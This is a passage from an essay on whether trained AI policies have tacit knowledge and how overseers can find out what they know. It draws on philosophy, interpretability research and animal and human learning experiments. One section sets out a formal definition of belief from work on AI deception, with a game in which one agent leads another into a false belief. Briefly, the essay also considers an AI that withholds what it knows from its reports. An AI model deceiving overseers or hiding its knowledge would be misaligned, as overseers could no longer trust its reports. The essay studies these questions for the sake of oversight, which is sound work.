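- *Causal systematicity.* Where several input-output pairs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism helps to produce all of them. One mechanism would handle every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and a different one every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate.
- *Syntactic structure.* The inputs that belong together share some physical property, and this property brings the common mechanism into play. Davies's "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.

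A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers as one with a shared mechanism for sentences about the Eiffel Tower, but it would fail the condition of causal systematicity. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by altering their internals, because a change to the shared mechanism should affect the answer to every sentence about the tower, while a change to one memorised sentence-answer pair should affect only that answer.

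The main test for attributing tacit knowledge to a policy is whether one internal state explains a whole family of its behaviours. For example, a robot that delivers from ten loading bays to ten offices has 100 possible trips. On 30 of them, the shortest route goes through a door that was locked throughout training, and the robot takes a detour each time. If one component of its network is responsible for all 30 detours, disabling that component should send the robot to the locked door on those trips and leave the other 70 unchanged.

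The other 70 trips matter because a common cause is easy to find. The battery is a common cause of every detour, but removing it stops every trip, so it has no special connection with the door. The same caution applies to tests that retrain the policy. If engineers unlock the door and let the robot practise only one of the 30 trips, a network with a single state for the door should start using the door on the other 29. But a network uses the same parameters for everything, so practising one trip may change others for reasons unrelated to the door. The result is therefore good evidence of a single state only if the robot's behaviour changes on the other 29 trips and not on the 70 that don't involve the door.

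Davies's conditions establish that some information underlies a whole pattern of behaviour, but which information it is, and so *what* the policy tacitly knows, can still be disputed. A single component behind the detours might register that the door is locked, or only that this corridor is a bad one. In both cases, the policy would make the same 30 detours, and disabling the component would stop them. Likewise, a single state behind the grid policy's hot-afternoon habit might track either the sagging line or the faulty meter. To find out which, an experimenter would have to vary the sag and the meter's error separately and see which activates the state.

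### How tacit knowledge differs from belief

Even someone who accepts all this might hesitate to call it knowledge, since knowing something usually involves believing it. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, introduced the term *subdoxastic*, roughly "below belief", for states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He identified two features that distinguish them from beliefs.

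Beliefs are normally accessible. Cooperative, attentive adults will generally say what they believe if asked, and they can usually also say *that* they believe it. These abilities are different, because toddlers can often agree that something is so without being able to answer the question "Do you believe that?" Stich's examples of inaccessible states include those behind depth perception. Béla Julesz showed people two identical random patterns of black and white dots, one to each eye, and they saw no depth. When he shifted part of one pattern sideways, that part seemed to float in front of or behind the rest. The viewers' visual systems must have registered the small difference between the patterns, but the viewers could report only that some dots looked nearer.

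Beliefs also combine freely with one another in inference. Stich called them "inferentially promiscuous". If someone believes that Chomsky is seriously mistaken if English has a certain grammatical rule, and also believes that English has the rule, they may well conclude that he is mistaken. They won't draw that conclusion if the rule is stored only in the part of their mind that processes language, even if their speech reliably follows it. A subdoxastic state, such as this stored rule, may take part in something like inference, but only within a narrow system and with a limited range of results.

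Gilbert Harman argued that perception is inference from the stimulation of the retina onward, and that those stimulations therefore count as beliefs. Stich accepted that perception and ordinary inference might turn out to be similar processes, but rejected the assumption that only beliefs can take part in inference. He argued that calling all these states beliefs would hide a psychological difference, which would then need a new name.

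In another of Stich's examples, E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched picture, but generally could not say why or even identify a difference. Stich thought some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. He contrasted this with asking a person for her mother's maiden name, which brings to mind a belief she already had. Asking about the pupils would more plausibly lead the men to form a new belief, perhaps with the help of the subdoxastic state. So an overseer who gets a correct answer from an AI system cannot assume that the system had the answer in that form before the question.

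Stich allowed one exception to his rule about access. If some mechanism blocked a state from being reported, as psychoanalysts say happens with unconscious beliefs, people might still call it a belief. This exception would cover an AI system that had learned to withhold something it could otherwise use freely, but not a steering network that has no way of reporting anything.

Evans drew the line in a similar place by comparing a person with a rat. A rat that has been made ill by a food avoids it afterwards. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may also avoid it, but she could equally warn a friend, feed it to an enemy or eat it to kill herself. The rat's state serves a single project. Evans thought it essential to a belief that it can serve many, and that what it leads to depends on the person's other beliefs.

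This comparison separates the four policies more finely than a simple contrast between belief and skill does. A network trained for one reward resembles the rat. A goal-conditioned policy could use the same information about a locked door to take another route to an office or, if told to park somewhere quiet, to wait beside the door. A language-model agent can use some of its information for almost anything that words or computer commands allow, but it might also have habits as isolated as the rat's.

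### What a question can reach

Philosophers and psychologists have also tried to say what makes information explicit, which need not be the same as what makes it a belief. David Kirsh argued in 1990 that explicitness depends on how quickly the system itself can get at the information and use it, not on whether the information is written down where an observer could read it. The strictest version requires *constant time*, meaning the number of steps does not grow with the amount the system has stored. A telephone directory sorted by name makes it easy to find a person's number, but finding who has a given number could mean reading the whole book, even though the answer is printed in it.

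On Kirsh's account, the distance to the exit is not explicit for the robot whose table contains the entry 0.729. An outsider can calculate from that entry that the exit is four steps away, but the robot can only compare one entry with another. The same applies to information that somebody decodes from a network with a powerful enough tool. If a reporter has to do a long calculation on a policy's internal state, its answer may be true without being information that the policy could use.

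Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner, two psychologists, proposed in 1999 that knowledge can be explicit to different degrees. They start from a full statement of knowledge, such as "I know that this door is locked", and ask how much of it the system represents:

- Only the property: a state stands for *locked*, and nothing represents which thing is locked.
- The property and its bearer: the system represents *this door* as locked.
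- The fact: it represents this as how things actually are, as opposed to how they were or might be.
- The knowing: it represents itself as knowing this, as opposed to guessing it.

Anything explicit at a later stage must also be explicit at the earlier ones. A state that represents only *locked* can still guide action well. If it becomes active exactly when the robot approaches the locked door, the robot will turn away from that door without representing which door it is. Dienes and Perner consider this the most important kind of implicit knowledge.

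These accounts differ in what they imply for an overseer who questions a system. Davies's conditions imply nothing about whether the system can answer, because a mechanism could meet all of them while running straight from the camera to the wheels, with no connection to an output that forms words. Stich's condition of access is close to what the overseer wants to know, and access often fails because of inferential isolation, since a state that combines with little else is unlikely to influence an answer. Dienes and Perner's scale indicates how much an answer could contain. A system would have to represent the fact to assert that this door is locked, and represent its own knowing to say whether it was sure. By Kirsh's measure, a system may also hold information that it cannot reach in the time it has to answer.

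A language-model agent may answer a question correctly without drawing on the state that guides its action, because it can answer from what it learned in pretraining and act on a habit from reward-based training. If one state were responsible for both, altering it should change both the answer and the action.

### Davies against Budding on neural networks

Davies himself doubted that most neural networks could have tacit knowledge. They usually represent a thing by a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern shifts with the context. The pattern for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee don't all share a single physical property, nothing guarantees that they will set off the same mechanism. The network then lacks syntactic structure, and Davies thought it must therefore lack causal systematicity too.

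Budding replies that he asked for too much. She requires a similar property rather than an identical one, so inputs with related meanings need only lie close together in the vector space a network uses to represent them. In language models, an embedding layer turns words into vectors, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. She argues that this closeness can lead the network to process related inputs through the same mechanism.

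A good reason to relax the condition is that the strict version would put a network with slightly shifting patterns in the same class as a lookup table, even if only the network could handle new inputs correctly. In language models, the relaxed version may be unnecessary for many sentences. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, gives the word "Eiffel" the same input vector wherever it occurs, and its later layers mix in the context. Sentences that contain the word therefore already share a property in Davies's strict sense. Budding's weaker condition matters when the same landmark appears under different descriptions.

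Her evidence for causal systematicity comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in language models in 2022. They first corrupted a model's input so that the model could no longer complete a sentence about, say, the Space Needle. Then they restored its internal activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. The most important were in certain middle layers. They then changed the parameters in those layers, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases of the original sentence and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, as one would expect if the model used a single mechanism for all sentences about the tower's location.

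Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because some edits failed to spread or affected unrelated facts. A more serious problem is that Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023 and found that edits in other places succeeded about as well. If engineers can make the model place the tower in Rome by editing layers other than those where the fact seemed to be, a successful edit does not show where the fact was, or that one mechanism held it. The edit might add something new that overrides the original. If removing a mechanism made a whole family of answers disappear, that would be stronger evidence, although networks often contain spare mechanisms that could take over and mask the loss.

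*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) covers more of this research and divides what language models might understand into three tiers. *Conceptual* understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts into particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes in those facts. *Principled* understanding replaces a collection of facts with a compact rule that links them.

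Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the conceptual tier is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and was most active only when the bridge was the topic. This pattern alone might be mere correlation, but the researchers also fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form. The model answered that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature plays a causal role. The experiment shows that the feature can control what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about how the model usually talks about bridges, because the setting was so far outside the normal range.

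The principled tier has a close counterpart in Evans's language. In *grokking*, a network spends a long time apparently just memorising its training examples, then suddenly starts to handle new ones correctly. The network typically becomes simpler inside as this happens, like a speaker who first learned 100 sentences one at a time and then replaced them with 20 words.

Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that such mechanisms coexist with cruder ones. The same model may use a compact rule for some inputs and rely on memorised text or shallow correlations for others. An investigator therefore has to assess tacit knowledge one task at a time. Finding that a model has tacit knowledge of where landmarks are gives little reason to expect that it has tacit knowledge of how a power grid works.

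### A policy trained only by reward

Budding's argument is about language models, and much of it depends on their inputs and outputs being words, which are easy to describe semantically because they already have conventional meanings. A steering network takes in pixels and puts out motor commands. An observer could describe one of its responses as "door ahead, so turn left", but no convention makes that the right description. Budding mentions an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but relied on a watermark on all the horse pictures. An observer who described its inputs as horses would have been wrong about what it was responding to.

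Beckmann and Queloz discuss one way to supply the missing meanings. On some theories, a state represents a thing if it has the function of doing so, and it can acquire that function through selection. Training is a kind of selection, since it keeps the internal states that improve performance. This reasoning applies to training by reward as well as to training on text, and under reward, what a state represents depends on what earned the reward. If sagging lines never affected the grid policy's score during training, on this account no state of the policy could have acquired the function of tracking the sag.

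Syntactic structure is harder to carry over. Camera images are not divided into words, and two views of the same door can differ in almost every pixel, so any grouping of inputs has to develop in the network's later layers. Training by reward favours groupings that help to choose actions. The network may represent two different doors almost identically if both require a left turn, and may represent one door in two ways if it requires a left turn when approached from the north and a right turn when approached from the south. It could then have a single mechanism for "turn left here" but none for "this door is locked". Training on many goals should make a separate state for the door more useful, because the door affects each goal differently. This is a reason to look for such a state, but it does not show that one exists.

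Causal systematicity applies equally to networks trained on reward alone, since the condition concerns how a system works, not how it was trained. Budding's evidence for it comes from editing facts that language models had learned by predicting text, so it does not show what a network learns from reward alone. For a language-model agent, the evidence bears on knowledge from pretraining but leaves open whether a habit later learned from reward depends on one state or many.

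## What people and animals show about skill without statable knowledge

Psychologists can't ask a rat what it knows about a maze, so they look for behavior it would show only if it had learned particular facts. People can answer questions, but their answers often don't match what they do. Experiments on both help show what an observer may conclude from a learner's success at a task, or from its failure to say how it succeeds.

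### Rats in mazes and at levers

A 1930 experiment by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik suggested that rats can learn a maze without a reward. Many psychologists of the 1920s thought that an animal learns by repeating whatever brought it a reward, so a rat should learn a maze only if it finds food there. Tolman and Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on. On the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze, the third group made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had always found food. They had apparently learned the layout during the days without food, which psychologists call *latent learning*.

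The junction robot's Q-learning could not match this sudden change. Its estimates would stay at zero for ten days, and the first meal would raise only the estimate for the last turn. Each run passes value back by one junction, so it would take 14 runs to reach the first junction. Some model-free methods credit every step of a run at once, but they would also credit the rat's wrong turns. The rats that never found food did improve a little, perhaps because leaving the maze was a small reward. That complicates the case, but it doesn't easily explain so sudden a change.

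*Outcome devaluation* is a more precise test. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind free. Then, away from the lever, they made one group of rats ill after it ate the earned pellets, and another group ill after it ate the free ones. When they returned the rats to the lever, which now delivered nothing, the first group pressed less than the second. These rats could not have learned to press less during the test, because no pellets came. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

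Evans's example of a rat whose aversion to a food serves only to make it avoid that food is therefore too simple. These rats also used what they had learned about the food to decide whether to work for it. But Adams found in 1982 that extended training could remove this flexibility. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500, even though the heavily trained rats no longer wanted to eat the pellets.

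People make similar mistakes when they set out for a new office and arrive at the old one. *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How* (Stephens and Felix, 2020) quotes this example in its case against intellectualism. The effect of overtraining has been harder to reproduce in people than in rats, though. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people's behaviour more habitual.

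The heavily trained rat behaves like a Q-learner whose estimate for the lever is out of date. Yet it refuses the pellets when they are in front of it, so it has learned that they are bad. A habit can fail to use a fact that the same animal uses elsewhere, so someone who watched only its lever pressing would wrongly conclude that the rat had learned nothing about the pellets.

### The two-step task

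Devaluation tests each animal only once. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues devised a game that tests for planning repeatedly. Seventeen adults each played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. In each round they first chose between two symbols, here called A and B. A led to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue one otherwise, while B did the reverse. On either screen they then chose between two options, each with its own chance of paying out money. Those chances drifted between 25 and 75 per cent, so the players had to keep learning.

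Rounds with a rare transition show which strategy a player is using. Suppose a player chooses A, lands unexpectedly on blue, and wins. A player relying on simple reinforcement should favour A after the win, but one who uses the map of the game should favour B, the usual way to reach blue. If both screens had seemed worth 0.5 and the win raises blue to 0.6, then for the second player A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

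| Last round | Simple reinforcement favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | The same symbol | The same symbol |
| Rare screen, win | The same symbol | The other symbol |
| Usual screen, no win | The other symbol | The other symbol |
| Rare screen, no win | The other symbol | The same symbol |

The players used both strategies. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, and this effect depended on whether the transition had been rare. Individually, 14 of the 17 players showed the reinforcement effect, 10 showed the planning effect and 7 showed both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two strategies, the median player's choices were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based.

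The scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, reflected planning as well as model-free learning, in about the same proportion as each player's choices did. This was more surprising, because the activity tracks the gap between expected and actual reward, and neuroscientists had taken it for the signal of a separate model-free learner. Daw and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which is that a planning system helps to train the habit system. The habit system stores the actions chosen by planning and later produces them without planning. If so, a habit could fit the structure of the world because the planning system had already worked out that structure.

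Later studies have shown that results in the two-step task depend heavily on its details, so failing to plan in it is poor evidence that someone can't plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) found in simulations that planning doesn't improve performance in the original version, so even someone who can plan has little reason to. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) used a newer version that rewards planning more. In a 2025 study of brain damage, *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, neither the patients nor the healthy volunteers showed any planning in the two-step task, but a harder board game revealed that the patients planned less deeply.

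Inferring the mechanism from the pattern of choices is also risky. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that people who received fuller instructions planned almost all the time, which suggests that some apparently model-free choices came from players who had misunderstood the game. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) examines whether apparent habits are really short sequences of actions that people select as a unit, and reports experimental evidence for both model-free learning and action sequences. Conversely, Thomas Akam and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a model-free learner can imitate planning if its memory includes which screen last paid out. It then needs only a habit for each case, such as "after a win on blue, choose B". Some networks trained without a model produce the same pattern of choices as a planner.

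### H.M. and the mirror

In 1953 surgeons removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of a 27-year-old man's brain, and much of the tissue around it, to treat his epilepsy. The man, who was known until his death as H.M., afterwards forgot new events almost at once. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is hard at first because the movements look reversed. Over three days he became faster and more accurate, although each day he did not remember doing it before.

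Several philosophers have used this result against intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, because H.M. seemed to gain know-how though he could not learn new facts. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reply that H.M. received spoken instructions every time and used them. They think that a skill combines knowledge of what to do with *motor acuity*, the precision and smoothness that come with practice, and that H.M. improved only his acuity. A tennis player who had to be told every day what a racket is for would not count as skilled.

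Stanley and Krakauer also deny that people must be able to put factual knowledge into words. They describe a punch-drunk boxer who can't explain how to fight a left-hander but can throw the correct punches and say "this is how". If that counts as stating his knowledge, people can state nearly all their know-how. If it doesn't, there is also some ordinary factual knowledge they can't state, such as knowing that *this* object, whatever it is, is partly hidden.

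Schwartz and Drayson, in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, doubt that instructions held in mind for a few minutes amount to knowledge, which is usually thought to be stable. Stanley and Krakauer say that skill draws on a large and growing store of facts, but H.M. could not build up such a store. If his tracing was a skill, he is a counterexample to their view, and if it wasn't, his case shows little about what skill requires. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, see an apparent contradiction in an argument that makes skill depend on knowledge while treating the two as separate kinds of thing.

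De Brigard goes back to H.M.'s results in *Know-How, Intellectualism, and Memory Systems* and shows that the evidence is also less tidy than either side assumed. Milner's team had H.M. find a path by touch across a board of 100 bolts, where the wrong bolts clicked. Healthy people learned the path in about 17 attempts. H.M. had not learned it after 215 attempts and 2,877 errors. He improved at following a target on a turning disc, but levelled off at about half the success of healthy volunteers. Classifying the bolt path as a set of facts and not a skill would mean defining skill by what H.M. could learn. He could also learn some facts. When he had to pick the famous name from a pair, he was right for 88 per cent of people who became famous after his operation, and he could give precise information about a dozen of them.

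In 2010 Shumita Roy and Norman Park taught D.A., a patient who also had severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides, to use new tools built from a construction toy. One tool, for example, moved a wheel along a path. During training he was as quick as healthy volunteers, but after a short distraction he could no longer show how to use the tools. In the last of three sessions, the experimenters first put the wheel or other object in its proper place, and D.A. then used the tools as quickly and accurately as the volunteers did, without further instructions. Immediately afterwards he could also answer questions about what each tool did, which he had failed to do before.

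De Brigard concludes that whatever guided D.A. was fleeting and probably not the kind of memory that people can report, and that such data don't settle the debate for either side. They do show that the results depend heavily on the test. D.A.'s ability appeared only in the right setting, and he may have answered the questions by remembering what he had just watched himself do. So a correct answer given after a performance can describe the performance rather than whatever produced it.

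### Learning rules without being able to state them

Healthy people also learn things they can't explain. In 1967 Arthur Reber asked students to memorise strings of letters that looked random but all came from a small diagram of permitted sequences. He then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to judge which new strings followed the same rules. People in such experiments typically get 60 to 80 per cent right, when guessing would give 50, but few can state the rules. Reber called this *implicit learning*.

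Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent found an even sharper split in 1984. Their volunteers ran a simulated sugar factory by choosing the size of its workforce each round, with a target output of 9,000 tonnes. The hidden rule was

$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + \varepsilon$$

Here P is output in thousands of tonnes, W is the workforce in hundreds, and ε is randomly −1, 0 or 1. The previous round's output matters as much as the current workforce. After an output of 5,000 tonnes, a manager needs 700 workers to reach the target, because 14 − 5 = 9, but after 9,000 tonnes the manager needs 900. Practice made the volunteers better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about it, while verbal instruction improved only their answers.

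It is tempting to conclude that practice had given people unconscious knowledge of the rule. In 1994 David Shanks and Mark St. John argued that experiments like these had not established any such thing. They set two conditions for inferring unconscious knowledge from a failure to report:

- The *information criterion*: the question must ask for the information that actually guides the behaviour.
- The *sensitivity criterion*: the test must be sensitive enough to pick up all the relevant conscious knowledge, including fragments that a person holds with little confidence.

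Reber's students may have failed the test because they were asked about the wrong thing. If they had noticed only that some pairs of letters were common and others never occurred, they could have sorted many of the new strings and still truthfully said that they didn't know the grammar. In 1984 Don Dulany and colleagues asked people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the marks accounted for how well those people had sorted the strings. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only the permitted pairs of letters did nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings.

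The factory managers may not have learned the equation either. Zoltán Dienes and Richard Fahey found in 1995 that people managed best in situations where they had already hit the target, as someone using a lookup table would. If so, asking them how output depends on workforce would not reveal what they had learned. It would be better to describe a situation they had met and ask how many workers to hire.

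An overseer who questions a policy can make the same error. If the grid policy responds to a pattern in the meter and the overseer asks whether the line is sagging, a reporter may truthfully answer "no" without revealing the pattern. To ask the right question, the overseer needs some idea of what the policy uses, which is what the overseer wanted to find out.

### Better questions about a card game

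What players in the Iowa gambling task appear to know can depend heavily on the questions they are asked. Players take cards one at a time from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry losses so large that ten cards cost the player $250 on average. The other two pay only $50 a card but gain the player $250 over ten cards. In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues stopped the game after 20 cards, and again after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. Before healthy players could say which decks were better, they began to favour the good ones and to sweat slightly when about to choose from a bad one. The researchers concluded that unconscious bodily signals had guided the players.

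In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game with more detailed questions. They asked players to rate each deck, to estimate what it would win or lose on average, and to say which deck they would pick if they had to stay with one. Players who chose well nearly always gave answers that justified their choices, and their answers often pointed to better choices than the ones they made. The earlier interviews had apparently not been sensitive enough to detect what players knew.

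Detailed questions may, however, lead people to draw a conclusion they had not yet drawn, as Stich suspected of the men who looked at the photographs of the girl. A player who can say which deck is best may also be choosing for some other reason. In 2007, Navindra Persaud and colleagues tried to avoid verbal reports by letting people bet on their own decisions. In the card game and in a version of Reber's task, people often failed to bet high on good choices, which suggests that they didn't know the choices were good. Critics replied that cautious people may bet low even when fairly sure. Betting also has to meet the sensitivity criterion.

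### What experts leave out

Experts usually want to explain what they do, but they leave much of it out. In 2014 Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening an airway through the neck, and compared the lessons with a full list of steps compiled from interviews with six surgeons. On average, the three teachers left out 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. In later interviews they described 44 per cent of all the steps unprompted, and 66 per cent once the interviewer used structured questions.

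So better questions could have elicited much of what the surgeons left out. But the list came from surgeons' own accounts, so it omits anything that none of the six could state, and the true share of unstated skill may be larger. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whom Stephens and Felix quote, similarly wrote in 1983 that workers can generally report the rules they use to coordinate a task, but cannot describe how they control the practised movements within it or what information they use.

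People also give wrong explanations of their own behaviour. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. From left to right, shoppers chose the pairs 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the time. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that it was well known, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their behaviour and instead offer a plausible theory, much as an onlooker would.

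The stocking study is weaker evidence than it looks. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers probably compared the pairs one at a time and tended to favour the latest. Position would then matter only because it set the order of inspection, and a shopper who said the last pair had seemed better made would be correctly describing the immediate cause of her choice. Even so, a fluent and sincere explanation is not enough to show what produced an action. An overseer needs to change the supposed cause and see whether the action changes, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the word pairs.

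### How far a policy resembles a habit

Many researchers treat model-free learning as a theory of habit. The strongest support comes from devaluation experiments, in which a Q-learner and an overtrained rat both keep taking an action that led to a reward after the reward has lost its value. But psychologists often define a habit as a direct link from a situation to a response, with no connection to any outcome. A Q-table stores more than that, because each entry estimates how much reward will follow an action in a given situation. A policy learned by policy gradients without a value function is closer to that definition of habit.

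Habits also have a different history from the junction robot's policy. The lightly trained rats pressed the lever for what it brought, and only later pressed it regardless. A person who drives to the old office by mistake once chose that route for a reason and can still remember it. The robot never had such a reason. A language-model agent's history is closer to that of a habit, because the agent learned facts before it learned from reward. A rat or a person can also use other abilities to notice a mistake and correct the habit, while a steering network may have no other abilities to use.

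Ashton and Franklin take the analogy further and argue that model-free agents can act *intentionally*. In the popular division of human thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, they class a trained policy with System 1 because it reacts without reflection. But people can also act intentionally out of habit, as a driver does when changing gear without thinking, so intention doesn't seem to require planning. Ashton and Franklin then apply a legal definition, under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. For a trained policy, the reward supplies the want. Training made the action more likely because it tended to bring about the outcome, and this stands in for the belief.

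Ashton and Franklin wonder whether this stretches "belief" too far, since a model-free agent doesn't know what its action will change. They suggest testing instead whether the agent would count the absence of the outcome as a failure, which might show up as a fall in its value function. They also warn that psychologists dispute the division into two systems, and that slow thinking may be more of the same processing rather than a different kind.

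The comparison with human habits is the weakest step in Ashton and Franklin's argument. They rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who counts a habitual action as intentional only if the person can become conscious of the intention behind it or consciously formed a relevant intention earlier. The driver passes this test because she can say why she changed gear. A policy trained only by reward has a training history but no such intention to recall. Ashton and Franklin conclude that such agents may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained them. They accept that the agent can neither predict the effects of its actions nor explain them, so an outside system with a model of the world would have to do both.

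Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusions about a policy's aims are based on the policy's reward. It could support the claim that the grid policy intends to keep its score high, but the overseers would still not know whether the policy tracks the sagging line or the faulty meter.

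## What can be proved about a policy's knowledge from its behaviour

Computer scientists have definitions of knowledge that apply to any machine with internal states, even one without concepts or language. These definitions make it possible to prove claims about what a policy knows. Several recent theorems show that a policy that is good enough at a wide range of goals contains a model of its world, however it was trained. What an overseer can conclude from these theorems depends on what "contains" means.

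### Knowledge attributed from outside

The standard definition comes from *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi. They were interested in networks of computers, where each process has only a local state, such as the messages it has received so far. On their definition, a process knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation in which the process would have the same local state. Suppose one computer sends another a message over an unreliable line. The sender does not know that the message arrived, because its own state would be the same if the message had been lost. It knows once it receives an acknowledgement, because the other computer sends one only after getting the message.

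In the 1980s, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling applied the same idea to digital circuits they designed to control robots. They proved what the states of those circuits implied about the robot's surroundings. For example, a designer might prove that a certain wire carries a 1 only when there is an obstacle ahead. A 1 on that wire then carries the information that there is an obstacle, although the circuit contains no sentence about obstacles and draws no inferences.

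This definition attributes far too much knowledge. A combination lock that stores the number 8,633 "knows" that the prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97, because that is true in every situation. For the same reason, it knows every other theorem of mathematics. What a machine knows also depends on which situations the analyst counts as possible. If the analyst considers only one building, where a certain door is always locked, then every robot and every chair in the building knows that the door is locked. If the analyst adds a second building where the door is open, the chair loses this knowledge without changing. Fagin and colleagues discussed the problem of unlimited logical knowledge at length and also studied stricter definitions, including one in which a process knows only what it can compute from its local state.

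The basic definition is best understood as an exact version of recoverable information. For example, the outsider who read the distance to the exit off the entry 0.729 first had to exclude every situation in which a move fails. The definition is most useful for showing that information cannot be recovered. If a slot machine and a dispenser would leave a policy in the same state, no reporter that reads only that state can tell which is there.

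Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a more demanding definition of belief in 2023, as part of an account of AI deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*: an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

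Their example is a game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. Attacking benefits the opponent only if the signaller is weak, and the opponent attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller would prefer to retreat, but it cares more about avoiding an attack, so it always defends. The opponent then doesn't attack, just as it wouldn't if it had seen that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. So the opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

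On this definition, the lock has no beliefs about prime factors, because no observation about them would affect when it opens. The definition might also distinguish the two explanations of why the grid policy lowers the load on hot afternoons. Engineers could retrain the policy with an extra input that reports whether the line is sagging. If lowering the load earns reward only because the meter misreads, the retrained policy would still lower the load when the input reported no sag, so the belief about sag would fail the second condition.

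However, this test shows what the reward depends on, which may not be what the original policy learned. The frozen policy has no input for such a report, so the evidence has to come from a policy with a different training history. Sahbane and colleagues accept this kind of dependence because they define belief by how an agent would adapt its behaviour.

The definition also ignores confidence. A cautious policy might lower the load whenever there is a one-in-twenty chance of a sag. It then acts as it would if it had observed a sag, and it would act differently if it had observed that there was none. It therefore counts as believing the line is sagging, even though the line is probably fine.

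### Acting without a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a machine can behave intelligently without any internal model. Many robots of the time built a map, planned a route on it and only then moved, so they coped badly when something changed. Brooks built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third made it head for distant places. The robot did not need to store where the chairs were, because it could sense them whenever it came near. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. He also suggested that moving and reacting were the harder part of intelligence, because evolution took far longer to produce animals that could do these things than to get from those animals to human reasoning.

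In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write that the success of model-free agents at many tasks has largely confirmed this view. But they point to growing evidence that such agents learn models that nobody built into them. Brooks's robots show that a machine can do without a map when its sensor readings are enough to determine its next action. It is less clear what a machine needs when it has to choose now between two many-step plans.

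An older theorem that seems to contradict Brooks is weaker than its title suggests. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 as *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, explain that the proof establishes only that there is a best regulator whose action is a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby called this function a model, but it may assign the same action to every state. For example, if holding a valve open keeps the pressure in a tank steady in any weather, a regulator that always holds it open is as good as any other. Its action is trivially a function of the weather, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

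### What general competence requires

The constant regulator succeeds because it has only one task. Richens and colleagues consider agents with many tasks, and prove that an outsider can use the policy of any sufficiently competent agent to calculate how the environment responds to actions.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that an agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state, and that the agent can see which state it is in. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that never chooses at random. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or what is inside it.

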